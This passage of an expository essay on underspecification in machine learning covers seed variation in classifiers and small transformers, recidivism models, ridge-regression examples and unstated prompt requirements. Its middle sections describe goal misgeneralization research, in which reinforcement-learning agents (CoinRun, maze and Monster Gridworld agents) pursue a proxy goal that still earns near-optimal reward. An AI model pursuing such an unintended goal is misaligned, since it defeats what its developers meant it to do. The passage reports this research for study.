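The spread on pixelated photographs was about 24 times the spread on clean ones. Random scatter in individual answers could explain the spread on clean photographs, but not the spread on pixelated ones. The test has 50,000 photographs, so if each model's answers varied independently from one photograph to the next, the standard deviation would be at most about 0.2 points. The spread on clean photographs is within that limit, and the spread on pixelated ones is more than ten times the limit. The seed must therefore have affected how well a model handled pixelation in general.

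However, the seed explains only a small part of the problem. Mean accuracy fell by 56 points when the photographs were pixelated, and all fifty models shared most of that loss. A model two standard deviations above the mean would still get only about 24% or 25% of these photographs right, compared with about 15% for one equally far below it. Choosing among the fifty would help someone who wanted a classifier for pixelated photographs, but changing the pipeline would help much more.

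The same group also tested classifiers that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They trained ten models that differed only in the seed and left one type of camera out of the training data. The models performed similarly on the familiar cameras but varied more on the unfamiliar one, so a clinic with that camera could not have used the ordinary test to decide which model to install. Ten models are enough to show this difference but give only a rough idea of the spread.

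A stress test can be small if there are only two candidate models. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) identifies the smallest test that can separate two models that agree on the existing data.

### 278 models that differ only in their seed

More recent evidence comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, changing only the seed. The training text consisted of geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code number, without its location, so a model had to work out a kind of map from the statements.

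Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The generalization test combined cities from both groups and accepted any answer within ten degrees.

The models' losses at the end of the initial training were all within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the combined groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing gives about 0.06, and always answering with the most common angle gives 0.10. Yang and Park counted a model as generalizing only if it scored above 0.205. Of the 278 models, 216 did not, and 15 reached 0.30.

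The loss poorly predicted which models these would be. The 27 models with the lowest losses included two of the best 15, and a random 27 would be expected to include one or two. To check whether the small remaining differences in loss could explain the result, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point at which each had first reached the same held-out loss. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. Testing the fine-tuned models on new examples from a single group would not have helped much to identify them either. The median score on that test was 0.89, and models that failed on the combined groups often did as well as those that succeeded.

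Fine-tuning has its own random seed, which could have caused some of this variation. To measure its effect, Yang and Park chose 43 of the models at random and fine-tuned each one ten times. The seed of the initial training accounted for 74% of the variation in the results. To see whether the starting weights or the order of the data mattered more, they also combined the starting weights from ten runs with the data orders from the same ten. The starting weights of the best original run gave poor results on average when combined with other data orders, and so did its data order when combined with other starting weights.

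Yang and Park suspected that the models differed in their internal representations, the patterns of activity a network produces for each city. They tested this by changing the representations directly. In one experiment, they supplied each city's true coordinates inside the network throughout training, which raised accuracy on the combined groups from 0.17 to 0.90. Supplying the coordinates of the wrong cities left accuracy at 0.17, so the benefit came from the correct geometry and not just from having an extra label for each city.

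In another experiment, they took two models that generalized badly and trained them to imitate the internal representations of one of the best models. Accuracy rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 in one and 0.27 in the other. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left both at 0.07, even though they came to agree with its predictions more often. The bad models had already made the same top prediction as the good one 81% of the time, so the difference between them was hard to see in their answers to familiar text.

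This result extends the idea of model underspecification from differences in how models handle new inputs, as with the fifty image classifiers, to differences in what they can learn next. A company that downloads a model to fine-tune it may care more about what the model can learn, which its published scores might not reflect.

A further experiment shows why a lack of variation can be misleading. Yang and Park trained models on text in which no statement connected a city in the Americas with one elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models scored above 0.205. The runs failed as uniformly as in a structural conflict, but no misleading cue caused this. The text contained little information about how the map of the Americas fitted together with the map of the rest of the world, and every model formed two separate maps.

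These findings warrant caution. The cities and their statements are artificial, and the networks have only six layers. Imitating a good representation recovered only part of the possible improvement, and Yang and Park could not identify which property of a representation makes it good. A simple measurement of whether the answer was already present inside the untuned network picked out the best models better than the loss did, but its top 27 included only seven of the best 15.

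A similar pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of real language models with public versions trained from different seeds. The models were taught invented facts, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in, and were then asked for the person's country. Accuracy on people for whom the models had never practised this question ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across ten versions with 160 million parameters, and from 0.30 to 0.54 across ten with 410 million. Training the weakest of the smaller models to imitate a stronger model's representation raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. All these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the seed matters as much in the largest ones.

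### What stays the same across seeds

The Pythia versions come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Results were mostly stable across seeds, with models of the same size reaching similar accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests and improving at similar points in training. Only two runs stood out, both of the largest size. Their loss jumped suddenly during training, so an ordinary check of the loss would have caught them.

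However, similar accuracy did not mean that the models gave the same answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual questions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each about equally often, two models would agree on 25% of the questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. They disagree on more than a third of the questions even though their total scores are nearly the same. Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, because such small models get many of the questions wrong, and two models that are guessing will often choose different answers.

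Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained on the same text with different seeds do not steadily become more alike as they improve. They compared the probabilities that Pythia models assigned to the next word or word fragment. Early in training, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then grew apart for a while as they began to use the context, even though their losses kept falling. After that they slowly converged again, and the larger models did so faster. For rare words, the models ended up less alike than they had been before training, when they all assigned roughly equal probability to every word or fragment.

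These results are compatible with those of Yang and Park. The seed had little effect on average scores, a moderate effect on individual answers and a large effect on what some models could learn afterwards. Whether a pipeline counts as underspecified therefore depends on which of these a person needs to predict. One seed may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how accuracy changes with model size. The choice of seed matters more to an applicant whose case depends on a single answer.

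### Seventy-eight models for one prisoner

Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release. Its results inform decisions about parole and sentence conditions. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) asked how much such an estimate would depend on which of several equally good models was used. They used records of about 17,500 releases and tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

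Singh and Castillo used simple scoring systems, which add up points for facts about a person and compare the total with a threshold. They searched for models with nearly the same error on the training data, within a tolerance of 0.01, and similarly small differences in error rates between groups. They found 78, any of which the prison service could reasonably have adopted.

Two models chosen at random from the pool gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people. The prediction for the other roughly 560 people in the test depended on the model. Since those people account for all the disagreement, two random models would disagree on one of them about 30% of the time.

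This is much less disagreement than the error rates alone would allow. Singh and Castillo derived the lowest possible average agreement for K models with a given average error. If r of the models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total number of disagreeing pairs is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that are wrong 30% of the time on average, the lowest possible agreement is 57%. Observed agreement was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

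The models made similar predictions but varied considerably in how many points they gave for a particular fact, so a prisoner who asked what had raised the score could have received different explanations from models that agreed on the result. Most disagreements about predictions concerned people whose scores were close to the threshold. Earlier studies of other crime-prediction data often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced disagreement, because every model in the pool had to treat groups similarly and could not raise a person's risk score for making progress in rehabilitation. Each such requirement removes some models from the acceptable set.

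For people on whom the models disagree, they propose using the lowest of the 78 risk scores, in keeping with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In the test, this policy wrongly labelled 28% of the people who did not reoffend as likely to do so, compared with 43% for single models chosen for accuracy alone. It also missed 31% of the people who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the single models. Deciding whether this trade-off is good requires a judgment about punishment and public safety, which cannot be derived from the near-optimal set.

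The study covers one prison system and one simple type of model, and the search produced only a sample of the near-optimal models. An equally accurate model outside the pool might still give a different prediction for someone on whom all 78 models agree. The models can also agree on a wrong prediction. Even with the lowest-risk policy, about 29% of the predictions were wrong, and for some of those people all the models in the pool made the same mistake.

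## Whether either kind implies the other

In the cows and camels example, a single missing photograph left both the task and the model open, but the two conditions do not always occur together. A simple, valid argument shows that an open task leaves many equally good models if certain premises hold. Those premises can fail, and the argument does not show that training will ever return more than one of those models. Having many equally good models does not imply that the task is open.

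### From an open task to many good models

Suppose that T₁ and T₂ are two readings of a task, that each gives one correct label for every input, and that the labels in the data follow T₁. The argument needs three premises:

1. The readings agree on the training distribution P, or differ on only a small share δ of it.
2. The allowed class F contains a predictor f₁ that follows T₁ and a predictor f₂ that follows T₂.
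3. The pipeline checks held-out performance and nothing else.

With the 0-or-1 loss, f₁ is never wrong, so the lowest possible risk is 0. f₂ is wrong exactly where the readings differ, so R(f₂) = δ, and f₂ belongs to the near-optimal set F(ε) whenever δ ≤ ε. In the cows and camels example, δ is 0, so both predictors belong to the set at every tolerance ε.

If the labels contain errors, the two risks still differ by at most δ, because the predictors have the same loss wherever they agree. But the argument then holds only if f₁ is near-optimal, which it may not be. In the surgical ink example, the classifier the doctors wanted was five points worse than one that used the ink.

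In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this argument for reinforcement learning, in which a learner (the agent) acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. If the total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behaviour in only one training maze in 200, an agent that reaches the corner perfectly but ignores the cheese loses at most 0.005 on average. It is therefore near-optimal for any tolerance of 0.005 or more. The proof shows that such an agent exists, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they did not model inductive bias, which affects whether training would find it.

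The premise requires agreement across the whole distribution, not just on the examples at hand. A single labelled sentence from AmbiBench fits two rules, but those rules disagree on about half of new sentences. A large labelled held-out set would show which rule is wrong, but its labels would then help specify the task.

Whether the class can represent both readings depends on what the designer lets the learner compute. A learner that can measure only the brightness of the tank photographs cannot sort them by "tank or no tank", even though that reading fits them. Every predictor that fits will sort by weather, and only the cutoff between dark and bright will vary. Lee and colleagues, who train several predictors to disagree with one another, acknowledge a similar limit: their method will not find a diverse set if only one function can fit the training data well.

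This premise can fail even in experiments designed to produce a tie. Teney and colleagues used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a photographed digit, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Each picture came from one of two classes, and in training all four matched the label, so a person would see four equally valid ways to predict it. Networks trained in the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit. Their accuracy was 99.8% when that digit determined the label and 50%, no better than guessing, when any other picture did.

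However, the readings were not equally easy for these networks to learn. When Teney and colleagues trained the same kind of network on collages in which only one picture was informative, its accuracy was 99.9% for handwritten digits, 92.4% for photographed digits, 80.8% for clothing and 68.6% for vehicles. A network that relied on the vehicle alone would have been wrong on about 31% of held-out collages. With a tolerance of one percentage point, only the handwritten-digit reading belongs in the near-optimal set, among networks that this training could produce.

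A pipeline can also check more than held-out performance. One labelled picture of a cow on sand would be enough to reject the background rule, but it would also remove the ambiguity in the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered a check based on regret, which is how far an agent's reward falls short of the best possible reward. They proved that if training makes the largest regret over all mazes nearly as small as possible, it cannot produce an agent that loses much reward in some maze by ignoring the cheese. This works only if the rewards are correct in the mazes where the goals lead to different behaviour, so someone must already have decided what the mouse should do there. Other checks narrow the choice of models without such a decision, as in the ridge regression example below.

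### Many good models can exist without appearing

Even when all three premises hold, we learn only that the near-optimal set contains both predictors. Training might return the same one every time.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end, and did so consistently across random seeds. The researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

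Agents generalized much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of the available reward, so it was still near-optimal within a 2% tolerance, but training was much less likely to produce it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that inductive bias will typically make one of the possible goals much more likely than the other.

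A grammar experiment by Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, gives the clearest evidence that an open task and variation between seeds don't always occur together. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model has to move "does" to the front. Every training question fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the auxiliary verb of the main clause. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-clause rule produces a grammatical question.

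Qin and colleagues then varied a secondary task, in which the models only had to copy statements. None of the copied statements showed how to form a question. With the same 50 seeds for each dataset, every model answered the familiar questions perfectly, but the results on sentences that separated the rules depended on what the models had copied:

- When no copied statement had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in the example, all 50 models failed to learn the main-clause rule.
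- When every copied statement had such a clause, the models strongly favoured that rule.
- With some mixtures, models whose behaviour settled down during training ended up close to either 0% or 100%, depending on the seed. Other models kept switching between the rules.

The questions were equally ambiguous throughout, so the ambiguity alone cannot explain why the seed mattered so much more in the mixtures. The copied statements do not rule out either way of forming a question, though they may hint at how sentences are structured.

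The choice of test can also affect whether retraining seems to matter. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents usually chose the gem, as if looking for the colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze with 100 agents whose training differed only in the random seed. Most again preferred the gem to the red line, but when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

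The likely reason is that a computer image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green. An agent can find a yellow line by either component, and training favours neither. An agent that used the green component would follow a green line. When the researchers replaced the textured background with black and offered a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Someone who tested only the red line against the gem could have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

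The preference for colour does not always hold either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular shapes and colours, some in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. In mazes with two objects, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Features of the first goal kept some of their influence after training on the second, and when the goals shared a feature, reversing their order could change the result considerably. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score was tested on pairs of objects it had not been fitted to, and in about 90% of them it correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. An agent's training history can therefore lead it quite reliably to one reading of the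 task, even if that reading is not the intended one.

### Ridge regression and the two rooms

A small calculation shows how an open task can have exactly one trained model. Suppose a building has a north room and a south room, and somebody asks for a predictor of "the room temperature" without saying which room. All the training data come from days when the heating was off and the rooms were equally warm. Let x₁ and x₂ be the temperatures of the north and south rooms, in degrees above or below their average, and let y be the label. In training, x₁ = x₂ = y.

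The predictor is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It makes no errors whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit perfectly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the average squared error. If the temperatures have a variance of 1, it minimises

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²),

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Let s be the sum of the weights. Since

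w₁² + w₂² = s²/2 + (w₁ − w₂)²/2,

the penalty for any given sum is lowest when the weights are equal. Setting both to s/2 leaves (1 − s)² + λs²/2, which is lowest when s = 2/(2 + λ). The solution is therefore

w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ).

With λ = 0.02, each weight is 0.495, and the average squared error on similar days is only 0.0001. The random seed cannot change this answer. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains that ridge regression always has a unique solution because the quantity it minimises is strictly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. As λ shrinks, both weights approach 1/2. In general, the ridge solution approaches the best-fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) describes as a well-known result.

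Now suppose the heating warms only the north room, by 10 degrees. The correct answer is 10 if the person meant the north room and 0 if they meant the south room. Ridge regression predicts 4.95, which is almost halfway between the two and correct for neither room.

We can defend this as a hedge. If both readings are equally likely, predicting 5 gives a squared error of 25 either way, while choosing a room gives an error of 0 or 100, which averages 50. But the hedged prediction is never correct, and some tasks don't allow a hedge. For example, no useful label lies halfway between "cow" and "camel". Similarly, D'Amour (2021) writes in *Revisiting Rashomon* that when several contradictory causal models fit the same observations, their average is rarely the right answer.

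Other procedures give different results from the same data. The lasso penalises the absolute sizes of the weights instead of their squares, so the penalty is the same for every split of the total between two non-negative weights. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce the error. The two inputs are identical in training, so both weights receive the same adjustments and the difference between them never changes. If that difference is d at the start, w₁ ends at (1 + d)/2.

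| Procedure | Final weights, north and south | Prediction when only the north room warms by 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.02 | 0.495 and 0.495 | 4.95 |
| Gradient descent from 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 |
| Gradient descent from 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 7 |
| Gradient descent from −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.02 | Any non-negative pair that adds up to 0.99 | Anything from 0 to 9.9 |

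The request is equally ambiguous in every row, and the same perfect predictors exist. If a random seed sets the initial weights, gradient descent is underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, but ridge regression is not.

Even the ridge answer depends on the units of the features, which have nothing to do with the request. If the north thermometer used Fahrenheit, its readings would vary more and need a smaller weight for the same effect, so ridge regression with a very small penalty would predict about 7.6 instead of 5. Analysts usually rescale their features to a common spread first, which restores the even split. But if we count the units as an arbitrary choice, the ridge pipeline is underspecified too, and retraining with new seeds would not show it.

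### A settled task with many good models

Suppose instead that the analyst must predict the building's daily energy use, which a meter records, so the target is clear. In suitable units, energy use equals x₁ plus random noise with a variance of 1, so only the north room matters, but the analyst does not know this. The rooms' temperatures are no longer identical in the training data, but they have a correlation of 0.99.

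A predictor that uses the north room has an average squared error of 1, all of it from noise. Using the south room instead adds the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which is 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02. Both predictors are near-optimal if the tolerance is 0.05. With little data, it is hard to tell which is better. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the south-room predictor would score better in about one in four held-out tests of 100 days, and in about one in 75 tests of 1,000 days. On a day when only the north room warms by 10 degrees, the two predictions differ by 10 units, and the south-room prediction is wrong.

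An analyst with 100 days of records has several good models, even though the target, the loss and the distribution are all fixed. More data of the same kind would eventually settle the choice between them. In the previous example, more data would never help because the two rooms had exactly the same temperature.

D'Amour and colleagues give a more extreme example with no noise. The correct output was a fixed linear function of the input, which they fitted using large networks with a random first layer and a trained second layer. In theory, two such networks with different random first layers have practically the same held-out error. However, a small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one network, could roughly triple that network's error and leave the other's almost unchanged, even though the same linear function still gave the correct outputs.

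D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem with polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait from many genetic variants. Theirs predicted the pressure inside the eye. Many variants nearly always occur together, so analysts usually keep one from each group. The researchers built 1,000 scores by varying which variants they kept. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants in the "non-British" group. The correlation between the scores' rankings in the two groups was only 0.135. All the scores were meant to predict the same thing, eye pressure, and the 78 models that disagreed about prisoners in Catalonia also shared one target.

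### Whether the data are part of the request

The example of the two epidemics that begin alike is harder to classify. If the specification includes the early case counts, it is compatible with two very different peaks, so the task seems underspecified. If the specification is only "forecast the peak", the task is clear, but the forecaster lacks evidence.

The second description seems better, because a specification has to convey what someone wants, and nobody collects case counts for that purpose. One way to check is to consider who could supply the missing information. Doctors could supply it by measuring how long patients remain infectious, but asking the health minister what they meant by "peak" would not help. In the cows and camels example, asking the person who wants the classifier would be enough.

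Telling the pipeline to get the peak right would not improve the forecast, because both pairs of rates would still fit everything known so far. So even if the designers told it only to fit the early case counts, and the peak was an unstated requirement like the visas that the travel assistant's developer forgot to mention, that omission cannot be the cause of the problem.

Rewards are hard to classify for a similar reason. In CoinRun, the program gives a reward for touching the coin, so anyone who reads its code knows the goal. But the agent receives only the rewards, and in training these fit "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" equally well. Whether the task is underspecified depends on whether we count the code as part of the specification or only the feedback.

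Monster Gridworld, a game built by Shah and colleagues, is a clearer example because the feedback could distinguish between the goals. An agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains one point for collecting an apple and loses one for touching a monster without a shield. A shield earns no points but destroys a monster on contact, so the best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards.

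Shah and colleagues trained some agents in 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them in 200-step games. After destroying the monsters, these agents still gave up apples to collect shields. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games, though they were less extreme than an agent that always prefers shields. Agents trained on 100-step games, which had seen the grid without monsters, did almost as well as those trained on 200-step games.

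Shah and colleagues note that the agents had received points for apples and never for shields, so their training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. They also attribute goal misgeneralization to "underspecified" feedback that is consistent with several goals. The two statements are compatible only if a goal counts as "consistent" with the feedback when an agent pursuing it would score well. The feedback showed that shields were worth nothing, but it did little to penalise an agent that behaved as if they were worth points, because situations without monsters were rare in training. The reward specified the task, but an agent could still earn a nearly optimal score with behaviour that suited a different goal.

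Another of their experiments used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from 2021. The prompt described a computer system that evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3, with "zero or more unknown variables", and requests the value of any unknown. Ten worked examples followed, each with two unknowns. Gopher generated the right questions for expressions with one or three unknowns, but it tended to generate a question even when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user supplied a value for 6.

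The examples alone would fit the rule "ask at least one question, then answer". The instruction excluded that rule, since it mentioned expressions with no unknowns and called for questions only about unknown variables. The prompt therefore specified the task, and Gopher failed to combine the instruction with the examples. The result is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a system can adopt the wrong reading even when the specification allows only one. It is not evidence about model underspecification, because all the answers came from one trained model.

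### The four combinations

The columns below describe what happens on unfamiliar inputs when somebody reruns a pipeline with a different seed or another arbitrary choice.

| | Behaviour stays much the same | Behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Task open** | Ridge regression with two equally warm rooms; question formation when no copied statement has a clause in the middle | Question formation with some mixtures of copied statements; maze agents choosing between a green line and a yellow gem |
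| **Task settled** | Predicting energy use with plenty of data from days when the rooms differ; a skin-cancer classifier that needs the surgical ink for its best score | Eye-pressure scores on the "non-British" group; epidemic forecasts, if case counts count as evidence |

A model can still be bad when the task is settled and the result is stable, as the ink example shows. Monster Gridworld belongs in the bottom row, but Shah and colleagues report averages over eight training runs, and we cannot tell from these how much the runs differed.

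Alternative models can also exist when results are stable across random seeds. Teney and colleagues studied classifiers that detect tumours in tissue images, which is a well-specified task. Earlier researchers had trained complete networks with ten seeds and found that accuracy varied widely on images from new hospitals. Teney and colleagues kept the internal features of one such network fixed and retrained only a linear classifier on top of them. Accuracy at the new hospitals then stayed at about 68% across seeds. A deliberate search found other classifiers based on the same features, the best of which reached about 82%. Teney and colleagues identified the best one using labels from the new hospitals, so a developer without such labels might not have known which to choose.

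### The case for a single description

Some researchers would argue that task underspecification and model underspecification are the same thing. On this view, the data and loss given to a pipeline are the task's specification, and every predictor in the near-optimal set is a possible reading of it. The task is then underspecified exactly when the set contains predictors that behave differently, which is also when the model is underspecified.

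Lee and colleagues call datasets underspecified and define the problem by the set of predictors that fit them. Teney and colleagues define an "underspecification gap" as the difference between the information in a dataset and the information required to perform a task as desired. They also trained three models that gave the same answer to a question about a photograph but relied on different parts of it. They describe each model as a different understanding of the task and take the differences as evidence that the task's specification is ambiguous.

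D'Amour's comment on Breiman's 2001 paper gives this view some support. He compares having many good models to a lack of identification in statistics, where the observations cannot determine which causal account is true. He thinks the only real solution is to engage more deeply with how the problem is set up, through more precise requirements, constraints based on knowledge of the subject, additional variables and better data collection. If the remedy for having too many models is to set up the problem better, it is reasonable to say that the problem was underspecified.

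A single description of both kinds captures the mathematics that the examples share. One label for a cow on sand rules out both a reading of the task and a predictor. The single description also avoids the sometimes hard question of whether a label such as "camel" records a fact about a photograph or shows how the labeler uses the word, since the label does both.

However, many models in the near-optimal set do not match anything a person could plausibly want. It is more natural to describe the fifty image classifiers as imperfect implementations of one reading of the task than as fifty different readings, which would have to include "name the object, but get this particular 80% of the pixelated pictures wrong".

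The single description also makes the openness of a task depend on the learner. Teney and colleagues measure underspecification by the share of the allowed predictors that fit the data but disagree elsewhere. Replacing a large network with the learner that can only measure brightness may change this share a great deal, but the tank photographs remain just as ambiguous. A prompt can also be ambiguous when there is only one model to answer it.

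Some versions also leave out settled tasks with unpredictable outcomes. Lee and colleagues include a predictor in their set only if its risk is below a small fixed number, rather than comparing it with the best available predictor. Every model of reoffending in Catalonia was wrong about far more than a few percent of people, so the set would contain none of them. Comparing each model with the best one would fix this, but would also bring back cases where many models exist and nobody disputes the task.

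The distinction matters most when deciding what to do about underspecification. Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally accurate models, because people need not give up accuracy to get a simple one. That is a good reason to choose the simplest model of energy use, provided it also works on the days that matter, but simplicity is a poor way to decide which room someone was asking about. Among D'Amour's remedies, a more precise requirement can come only from the person who made the request, while additional variables and better data collection provide facts about the world. Explaining more carefully what they want cannot tell an eye doctor which genetic variants affect eye pressure, and measuring the building cannot show which room the person meant.

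## What language models do with incomplete instructions

A prompt selects a behaviour from those a trained model already has, and the model's learned tendencies determine whatever the prompt leaves unspecified. The result can change when the same model runs the same prompt again, when someone rewords the prompt, or when the provider replaces the model.

Repeated answers differ because of chance. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It gives every possible token i a score zᵢ and draws one at random with probability

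pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The number τ is the temperature. If one token's score is 2 higher than another's, that token is about 7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, 12 times at 0.8 and 22,000 times at 0.2. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the highest-scoring token. Repeated sampling is relevant to task underspecification but not to model underspecification. Answers to an open request may reflect different interpretations of it, though answers to a clear but difficult problem can also vary.

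Rewording a prompt can also change the task, by adding a requirement that rules out some readings. If the new wording only rephrases the old, the possible readings stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the model. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rewording in open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. It compared ten minimal prompts with ten that gave a clear instruction and listed the allowed answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2–3% across the clear ones. The temperature was 0, so repeating the same prompt would have shown no variation. Some of this variation probably reflects weak models rather than an underspecified task, because a person who sees a question followed by four lettered options has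 little doubt about what to do. On a collection of news articles, clear instructions lowered accuracy.

Replacing the model comes closest to testing model underspecification, but a strict test would rerun one pipeline with different seeds, as in the experiments with 278 small transformers. A new commercial version usually comes from different data and methods, so a change in its behaviour doesn't show that either pipeline was underspecified. Developers still face a similar practical problem, because behaviour that nobody specified or tested may change when the model is replaced.

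### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

Yang and colleagues, who described the travel assistant with no instructions about visas, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They compiled 20 requirements that a developer could plausibly have for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. About a third of the 60 requirements came from prompts that developers had published. A language model generated the rest, either by listing possible failures or by analyzing the mistakes of smaller models, and human annotators selected the important ones.

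To build the prompts, they arranged each task's 20 requirements in a random circular order and put ten neighbouring ones in each prompt. Starting from each position in turn gave 20 prompts per task, with each requirement included in ten prompts and missing from the other ten. They ran each prompt on 100 test inputs. Short programs and a second language model then checked each output against all 20 requirements, including those the prompt left out. On a sample of 1,095 verdicts, the checking model agreed with a human 95.6% of the time.

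The main comparison used the August 2024 version of gpt-4o, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the reasoning model o3-mini, all of which were available by early 2025. Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of outputs.

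| Kind of requirement | Share of cases in which models met it unprompted |
|---|---|
| About format | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Proposed by brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Applies only to some inputs | 22.9% |
| Found through smaller models' mistakes | 21.5% |
| All requirements | 41.1% |

Developers had often spelled out things that the models would have done anyway. The requirements in the second-last row were included because other models had failed to meet them, which partly explains the low figure there. The overall figure therefore depends on who compiles the list, and a list made only from published prompts would have given about 65%.

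The results may also understate the harm for requirements that apply only to some inputs, because the checker counted a requirement as met when it did not apply. If one trip in five crosses a border and the model never mentions visas, the visa requirement still scores 80%.

How often models met a requirement also varied more across prompts when the requirement was unstated. The ten prompts that omit a given requirement differ only in what else they ask for, but the share of outputs that met the requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across them, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Some requirements conflict, such as explaining error handling and writing for people who barely know how to code. After Yang and colleagues removed every requirement with a clear conflict, the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for unstated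 ones.

They also compared three versions of gpt-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and three successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. When a requirement was unstated, an update lowered its score by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Between May and August, for example, gpt-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Prompts usually leave out many requirements, which raises the chance that an update will affect at least one of them. If the drops were independent, a developer relying on ten unstated requirements would have about a 46% chance of at least one drop this large at each update.

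A developer could easily miss the drop. Suppose a requirement applies to a fifth of inputs and the model violates it in half of those. Each output then has a 10% chance of violating the requirement, so the chance of seeing no violations in N outputs is 0.9ᴺ. The developer would have to read 29 outputs to bring this below 5%, even if they recognised every violation.

Two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, gave similar results. Models met 25.1% of unstated requirements, and after updates, performance dropped sharply on 4.3% of unstated requirements and 2.3% of stated ones. These models are now old, and newer ones may meet more unstated requirements. But successive models could still have different defaults, and developers who leave a requirement out of a prompt can't control which default the next model will have.

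### The cost of stating everything

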